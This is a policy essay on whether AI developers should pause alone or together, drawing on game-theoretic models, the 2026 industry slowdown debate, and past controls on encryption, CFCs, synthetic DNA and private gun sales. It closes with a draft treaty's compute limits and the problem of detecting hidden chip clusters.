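*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known formal version of the idea that competition makes AI developers careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

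A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. If there is a disaster, every team scores 0. If another team wins safely, the losers score 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival winning safely.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose and will drop all precaution if that lets it win. The stronger team can therefore set its precaution level no higher than 0.3, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team would rather let a careful rival win than gamble on winning itself. The leader can then raise its precaution to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the leader's precaution is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

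More teams make the race more dangerous, because the leader usually has a smaller lead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the danger. If the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, the chances fall to 50 and 80 percent.

This is good support for the claim that racing makes developers careless, but weak support for the claim that restraint by some moves development to the less careful. If a random team drops out of a five-team race, the average chance of disaster falls from 83 to 80 percent. If the leader drops out, the average stays at 83 percent, because the second team is on average as far ahead of the third as the leader was ahead of the second. The danger does not rise in either case, since all the teams use the same rule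 to decide how much risk to take and none is inherently more careful. Showing that a careful company's exit does harm requires the further assumption that its rivals are less careful.

The model gives more support to Decker's worry about leads. A leader that pauses and then rejoins the race has a smaller lead, and in this model a smaller lead allows less precaution.

### A rule that binds only one company in the chain

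Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a different kind of displacement, between companies that work on the same product. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
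2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model up to some level of safety.
4. The specialist pays to raise it further, or leaves it as it is.

Customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so early improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

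In the simplest version of the model, each unit of final safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the generalist and the specialist split equally. A company pays x² to add x units of safety. Without a rule, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches without the rule. The generalist can now stop spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything. The generalist's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the rule makes the product less safe, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4.

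The effect appears when the rule binds only the specialist and sets a minimum below what the companies would have done without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such rule backfires no matter how the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

Rules on both companies can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product is twice as safe as without rules and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise, because once the generalist had done its share, the specialist would have made more money by doing less than it had agreed. Both companies therefore have reason to want these rules, which may help explain why some AI developers ask for regulation.

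For AI policy, this suggests that if light safety duties fall only on companies that use models, such as Airbnb or a hospital, developers might do less about safety. The game has no rival developers and no second country, so it is not evidence that binding American developers would make Chinese ones more reckless. It also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This gives a regulator another reason to bind both developers and downstream users, and it makes the downstream users harder to bind.

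### Company pledges and the slowdown proposals

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to stop. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

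This is the displacement premise, used as a reason to abandon a partial control. It is a good reason if rivals would do more because Anthropic had stopped, or if Anthropic's research protects people from rivals' systems. But a company that earns money by continuing is badly placed to judge either point. Its competitors can make the same argument. If every company considers itself more careful than the rest, each can conclude that its own halt would do harm, and none will stop.

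The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, applies the argument to countries. He objected to an American regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", partly because it would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported his remarks in August, when Amodei held the opposing view.

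A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down. It set out three steps, sorted by how many others had to take part. Anthropic would take the first step alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

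Admitting evaluators takes away little of a company's lead, so Anthropic could do it without much fear that development would shift to less careful developers. The limits on pace would have reduced its lead far more, and Amodei wanted competitors to accept them at the same time. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

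Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Four days later, ABC News warned in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

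### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law may prevent competitors from slowing down together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade, and customers could argue that a pact to delay better products does that. Amodei had written that companies would need a government waiver to coordinate their pace, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

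Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. To win, the consumers must show that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

Researchers had foreseen that restraint by some developers could move work to less careful ones. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that when a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some work. The other developers would learn of the result and pause related work while the danger was analysed. The paper called this scheme promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

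A company may legally stop development alone, but that kind of halt is the most likely to send its customers elsewhere. If it first makes sure that its competitors will stop too, it risks a lawsuit. A statute that set the same limit for every American company would avoid this problem, since the companies would not need to agree among themselves, but it would not cover developers abroad.

By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require outside evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself, which he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

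### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander argues against the view, held by many people who worry about AI, that a company that fears its own product should stop making it. He calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which says that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its worried employees should resign even if they work on safety. Under the same definition, a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development even if it expects China to continue. Alexander complains that supporters of this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

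He does want a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, as the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care most about safety race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

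Plan C is a partial control with a time limit, and it depends on the careful companies having a lead they can use for precaution. If the most careful company stops today, someone else takes the lead. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, the new leader might be no further ahead of its rivals and less willing to use its lead for precaution.

Buterin rejects Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan to accelerate because "we are the good guys" fails this test, because the other side believes the same about itself. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist demand that America win the race, though Plan C's supporters are more thoughtful and speak more gently.

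A more practical objection is that the lead may be too short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's usable lead to be less than a month. If making powerful AI safe takes five years of work on average, an extra month gives researchers less than a 2 percent chance of finishing, by the same calculation as for other short delays. Several companies pausing together might have longer, but only if the next developer was far behind them.

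Anthropic also does not publicly accept that it is following Plan C. CA23 infers the strategy from the company's behaviour. Amodei writes that by "race to the top" he means that other companies copy good practices when they see recruits and customers rewarding those practices, not that a company should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This is a claim that L can be negative, and it gives Anthropic a reason to stay in business that does not depend on winning.

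### What the two sides' analogies assume

Alexander answered Buterin in late November or early December, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his answer. Alexander repeated that he would most like a mutual pause that includes governments and, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But he would not ask the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. For example, he opposes war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like nobody to have nuclear weapons, but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

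Pace offers different comparisons. In one, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. In another, a second militia prepares to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace thinks a good person should condemn both sides.

The comparisons differ in how much danger the better side creates by taking part. A Ukrainian soldier adds little to the danger Ukraine faces and helps defend against it, while the better doomsday company adds almost as much danger as the worse one. In the displacement formula, Alexander's examples make r small compared with R, so even a little displacement makes stopping harmful. Pace's examples make r and R nearly equal. The two writers could agree about how rivals would react and still disagree about whether to stop,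 because they disagree about how dangerous a careful company is.

Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for Plan C. He respects those who think the plan is doomed but is not sure they are right. However, he disputes that calls to stop do much damage to it, and he thinks people who resign from a laboratory and explain why help bring about a general pause. In his view, the practical differences between the two camps "are smaller than they may at first appear".

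### Limited and conditional pauses

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one leading company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It keeps its staff and moves them to safety research and improving its products. If the other companies do not follow, it starts training again.

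Irving calls this pause unilateral because one company goes first, but it is also conditional. The company can keep selling its existing models, so customers have less reason to leave and the company can still afford research. This should keep L low.

Companies could each promise to stop once the others do, but Irving doubts this would be easier than one company stopping first. Each company would have to decide whether its rivals had really stopped, often from ambiguous evidence. For instance, a rival might close its largest training run but carry on with hundreds of small experiments. Companies seldom act on evidence that depends on guessing each other's intentions. A company that goes first can define the pause to suit its own teams and work with others later on a definition that fits everyone.

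A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay in a 2023 online debate, pointed out that others have little reason to believe a company or country that announces a halt alone and without assurances. Amodei's evaluators could help by confirming that training had stopped.

### Whether others would follow

Much of the November debate comes down to a question of fact, whether one developer's halt makes the others more or less likely to halt. Let q₀ be the chance that the other leading developers stop if a company carries on, and q the chance if it stops first. Let B be the benefit of a general halt and C the harm done if the company stops and nobody follows. Stopping first is the better choice when

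(q − q₀) × B > (1 − q) × C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and has a 10 percent chance of happening anyway. If nobody else stopped, a company's three-month pause would raise the risk by half a point, because the company would lose some of its lead, and leaving the field for good would raise it by 5 points. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a general halt to about 14 percent, while leaving for good would have to raise it to 40 percent. It is therefore consistent to reject SURA and support Irving's pause.

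C is the displacement formula with its sign reversed, A(L·R − r), plus whatever protection the company's lead had provided. People who think every developer is about equally dangerous believe C is negative, so they think stopping is right even if nobody follows. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks stopping unilaterally would also hurt the chances of a global pause. On that view, q is lower than q₀, and stopping first is a mistake whenever C is positive. One reason q might be lower is that successful companies have more influence on governments, which CA23 lists among the arguments for Anthropic's strategy.

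The events of September are the best evidence that restraint spreads. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised almost at once to do the same. Amodei adds that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller step than stopping development. The companies may also have been reacting to the same alarming events, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, in which case Anthropic's example mattered less than it seems.

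There is no sign that the restraint spread to China. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro six weeks after the American companies endorsed a slower pace. But this is weak evidence about a real halt, because the American companies had only talked about slowing down and were still training new models.

A limited pause would provide much better evidence. If a leading laboratory stopped for three months with evaluators watching, its rivals' hiring, spending and training in those months would show whether they had slowed down or taken advantage. But the rivals would know that the pause might soon end, so some might wait and others might hurry to use the time. Their behavior could therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to a halt they expected to last.

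## What happened when earlier controls on technology were evaded

The fourth premise of the argument for binding everyone is that a wider control can restrain even unwilling developers. When people evaded controls on encryption software, ozone-depleting chemicals, made-to-order DNA and gun sales, governments tried to widen the controls, with very different results.

### Encryption exports and the foreign-availability rule

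For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, because the government feared its intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read foreign messages. The rule did not bind foreign software companies, and their customers did not need American products.

The foreign-availability rule in the Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Commerce Department to review whether the countries it was trying to restrict could get comparable goods elsewhere in sufficient quantity. If they could, making the control ineffective, the department had to stop requiring a licence unless the president found that lifting the control would harm national security. If the president found this, the government had to negotiate with the other supplier countries to cut off the supply.

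President Clinton exempted encryption from the rule in 1996. His order stated that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not argue about foreign availability in court without revealing secrets. Opponents argued about it in public. A Cato Institute paper pointed out that anyone abroad could download the source code for most popular strong methods for free from sites beyond the reach of American law, and called the controls futile at best. The Commerce Department considered American encryption better on the whole, and its report referred to a classified survey of 28 products.

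In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues published a much larger count, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997, and judged them about as good as American ones on average. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, an American standard with 56-bit keys. Triple DES, the most common of the stronger methods, has keys of at least 112 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that could try every DES key in one day would need about 72 quadrillion days to try every Triple DES key.

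Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. Hoffman and colleagues found products mainly by searching the web and posting requests to mailing lists, so a more thorough search may explain some of the increase. The count also does not prove that the controls caused foreign companies to grow, since the internet was raising demand for encryption everywhere. But these weaknesses matter little to whether encryption was available abroad, because a foreign buyer needs only one good product.

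The controls did affect people who used whatever encryption came with their software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. Customers who wanted stronger encryption went elsewhere. By 1998, Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier, had won half the European market for internet banking software. It broke into the business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

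The US government also tried to extend the control to other countries. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member decided for itself how strictly to apply the agreement, and none could recall source code that was already online, a problem that also applies to published model weights.

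Thirteen months later the United States gave up most of the control. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the rules of January 2000 kept a government review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. CSPRI, the university institute that published the 1999 survey, writes in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey "arguably" contributed to the change. Congress was also pressing for a change. A Senate committee had approved a bill to promote encryption exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

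Relaxing the rules was not necessarily a defeat. A National Research Council committee that included people from the intelligence world had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them, which is roughly what happened.

Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 and replaced its principle with a milder one. The new policy statement, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, says that multilateral export controls "are most effective" and that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". It calls for the government to seek matching controls from other countries and to limit unilateral ones to specific security and foreign policy interests. An official can meet that standard and still keep a control that buyers can get around,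 which the 1979 rule made much harder. Controls on advanced chips also meet the standard more easily than controls on encryption did, because foreign alternatives to Nvidia's chips are still much weaker.

### Trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted in a review of the treaty restricting CFCs that they do the same damage wherever they are released. A country that refused to give up CFCs would still benefit from the ozone layer that others were paying to protect. It might also attract the factories that other countries were closing.

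Governments adopted that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified it initially, but they included all the major producers. They worried about holdouts such as China and India, which made few CFCs but expected to sell hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products containing CFCs from them. A technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), explains that such provisions give countries a reason to join and also stop outsiders from benefiting from efforts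 they do not share.

According to the economist Scott Barrett, a treaty has to enforce both participation, so that countries join, and compliance, so that members do what they promised. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a trade restriction might enforce both.

Simple arithmetic shows why a threat to trade can grow stronger as countries join. Suppose a country would spend c a year on replacing CFCs and would receive aid of a if it joined. Its exports of products containing CFCs earn v a year, and members of the treaty make up a share m of its export market. Ignoring the small benefit to the country from its own cuts, joining is cheaper when

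m × v > c − a.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country earns $40 million from the exports, would spend $10 million to replace CFCs and receives no aid. It would gain financially from joining only once members buy more than a quarter of its exports. Each country that joins then raises the cost of staying out for the rest. Aid of $6 million would lower the threshold from 25 to 10 percent, so fewer countries would have to join before others followed.

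The treaty used aid as well as trade limits. According to a World Bank paper, it offered developing countries longer deadlines, technical help and money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. The treaty had 163 members by the OECD's 1997 review and 170 by 2000, and membership became universal in 2009, according to the WTO.

Because the trade limits and the aid worked together, nobody can say how many countries would have joined for either one alone. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members and limiting ozone depletion. It also describes new problems of non-compliance and smuggling. Some cheating has continued since every country joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several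 years, and they later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

Barrett doubts that the same threat would work as well everywhere. He warns that in climate policy, trade restrictions strong enough to matter "may lack credibility and legitimacy". CFCs were a small part of world trade, so members could shut out non-members with little harm to themselves. Almost every traded product involves some carbon dioxide, so a country that stopped buying all of them would greatly harm itself, and others might not believe its threat to do so. Barrett prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page notes that in January 2024 he and several co-authors again called for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

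### Made-to-order DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. In the mid-2000s some companies began screening orders by comparing them with the genomes of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members promise to screen, but a company can decline to join and still sell DNA.

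Screening DNA orders costs money because an expert has to review suspicious matches, and the price of DNA kept falling. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes an early attempt to screen more cheaply. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automated check without human experts. Critics objected that it was less effective than what many companies already did, and their criticism kept the voluntary standard from falling, as the manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 review found that most companies followed it.

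In a test published in 2024, a team led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 companies for DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The FBI had approved the test. The person placing the orders used a false name, had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt told a Senate committee that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the fragments and that none of them broke any law (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

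Twelve of the 38 companies belonged to the consortium, and at least ten of those twelve shipped, since only two of the 38 did not. The test was harder than an undisguised order for the virus's genome, which Epstein and colleagues say existing procedures should catch. But it showed gaps in voluntary screening inside the consortium as well as outside it, so recruiting the remaining companies would not by itself have closed them.

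Esvelt testified that the industry's consortium wanted Congress to regulate it, partly because no one tells companies which researchers and projects are legitimate. Another reason is that companies that pay for screening have to compete with companies that don't.

Some states have tried to act before Congress. California passed a law in 2022 on what its state universities may buy. A stricter Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021. The Maryland Tech Council had opposed it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. That argument helped defeat the bill, and Congress has still not passed the wider federal control.

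The White House has gone further than Congress. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they screened DNA orders, but the Trump administration set it aside before anyone had verified the declarations. Its replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and try to fool the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

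This penalty falls on buyers, but it also puts pressure on sellers. The 2015 review found that federal grantees and contractors were a very large share of the American customers for the longer kind of synthetic DNA, so a supplier that refuses to screen will lose much of its market. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers that sell only to them will feel little pressure, and it could encourage some suppliers to specialise in serving them.

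*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026) summarises what specialists told *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure NIST would get the money for it. Esvelt hoped suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many DNA-making machines that laboratories already own.

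Two bipartisan bills, one in the House and one in the Senate, could close the domestic gap. The House bill has been in committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), and both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the next Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials made a similar demand in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

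Such a law could also affect companies abroad. A Senate proposal described in AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers, wherever they are. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening worldwide without a treaty. The European Union is considering its own legal requirement. As with CFCs, a foreign company would have to weigh the cost of complying against the loss of customers, but a company with no American or European customers would lose no business by ignoring both laws.

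### Background checks on private gun sales

American federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check whether a buyer is barred from owning a gun, for example by a criminal conviction. Surveys suggest that Americans get 28 to 43 percent of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer, according to *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*. Several states have therefore extended the requirement to private sales, usually by having the buyer and seller go to a dealer who runs the check.

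If everyone obeyed, the number of checks should rise sharply. Suppose 28 of every 100 guns come from private sources and 72 from dealers. Checking the private transfers as well would raise the number of checks by 28/72, or 39 percent. If the private share were 43 percent, the increase would be 75 percent. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the laws exempt some transfers, such as gifts between close relatives.

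Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states*, looked for a rise in background checks in Colorado and Delaware, which extended their laws in July 2013, and in Washington, which did so in December 2014. For each state, they combined data from states without such a law into a "synthetic" state whose rate of background checks had closely followed the real one's before the change. They used any gap between the two rates after the change to estimate the law's effect.

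Background checks rose in Delaware by 22 to 34 percent, depending on the type of gun, but did not rise overall in Colorado or Washington. Other data suggested modest increases in checks on private sales in Washington and on private sales outside gun shows in Colorado. These increases were too small to show up in the states' totals, and Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues suggest that many private sellers may have ignored the law.

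All three states extended their laws to many people who had previously been free to sell without a check, but in two of the states most of them seem to have kept selling without one. The buyer and seller are often the only people who know about a private sale, and neither has much reason to report it.

The number of checks is an imperfect measure of whether the laws do any good. A person with a criminal record might give up looking for a gun because private sellers had become more cautious, and no check would be recorded. The 2026 study that gives the survey figures cites four earlier studies that linked such laws to lower homicide rates, though it describes the research as a whole as mixed.

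### What separated the outcomes

The table compares the four cases on conditions that could explain why some controls were easier to widen.

| | Sources open to outsiders | How easily officials could see a violation | Cost of staying outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hundreds of companies and free downloads | Hard, because people could copy files privately | None for foreign companies | The United States gave up most of the control in 2000 |
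| CFCs | Few producers, nearly all in member countries | Easy for non-membership, harder for smuggling | Loss of trade and aid | Every country joined by 2009 |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies, plus machines in laboratories | Fairly easy, by placing test orders | Loss of federally funded customers from 2027 | Mandatory for federally funded buyers only |
| Private gun sales | Millions of gun owners | Hard, because sales are private | A legal penalty, if caught | Checks rose in one state of three |

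A penalty and the chance of being caught deter evasion only in combination. Someone who cares only about money will obey a rule if d × F > c, where d is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and c is the cost of obeying. If a background check costs a private seller $50 in fees and time and the fine for skipping it is $1,000 (again invented numbers), the seller has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of being caught is above 5 percent. Raising the fine makes little difference if hardly anyone is caught.

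The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem for participation because its list of members is public. Officials could identify non-members from the list and restrict their trade, so d was 1. For compliance, members needed customs officers and atmospheric measurements to detect smuggling and secret factories. The American DNA policy has a similar advantage because anyone will be able to see whether a supplier has a certificate, although checking whether the supplier screens properly will require testing.

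Substitutes can help or hurt a control, depending on what they replace. When the United States tried to keep American encryption programs from foreign users, the control was easy to evade because foreign programs did the same job. Controls on CFCs were cheap to comply with because replacements could cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Advanced chips, like CFCs, have few producers, but advanced AI has no harmless substitute that would give a company or an army everything it wants.

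These explanations fit the four cases, but others might too. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The CFC treaty had almost every advantage, including aid for poor countries, so we cannot tell from its success which of them were essential. DeSombre (2000) subtitled *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular", a warning against treating the treaty as a model for others.

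The four cases are well documented and have contrasting outcomes, but they are not a random sample, so the one that ended in universal participation doesn't show how often leaking controls can be widened. The measures also differ and count software products, member countries, companies that shipped and background checks. CFCs are the only case with good evidence that the harm itself declined.

The CFC treaty shows that a control some countries evade can later be extended to everyone. This one success is not enough to support the fourth premise for AI, because countries had fairly little to gain by staying out of the treaty. A country that kept its CFCs could hope for cheaper refrigerators, while a government that rejects a limit on AI may hope for military superiority and be willing to accept much heavier penalties.

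## Whether a worldwide AI limit could bind those unwilling to obey

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a complete draft treaty that would bind every AI developer. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build it safely. They thought the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that governments lacked the will.

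The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that narrower halts would soon fail. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

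### Limits on training

The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Governments would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check the code and approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

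Many developers had already passed these limits when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four whose bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The range is wide because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settled for limiting compute because inspectors can measure it.

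A law-abiding company would follow the limit once its own government made it law. To restrain anyone else, inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

### Moving existing chips into monitored sites

Each government would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

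Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips would take a long time to break the limit. They assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second in practice. A training run of C FLOP on N chips then takes

C / (N × 10^15) seconds.

Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand chips would reach 10^24 in 28 hours.

Each government would search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and payments to owners who hand over chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be registered on the first day and clusters of 100 by about day 100. They do not expect the smallest clusters to be registered until the second year, long after their own deadline.

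A search run by each government would work against companies and criminals, but a government with a secret cluster would be in charge of looking for its own site. Its rivals would need ways to find hidden sites without its help. Military data centres would be especially hard to check because the treaty would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites.

### Finding hidden computing sites

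Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as sites get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

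These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. By the formula above, a secret site with 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly 300 times the treaty's proposed limit.

Sales records help put an upper limit on how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is or who is using it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret, so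 even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify its users.

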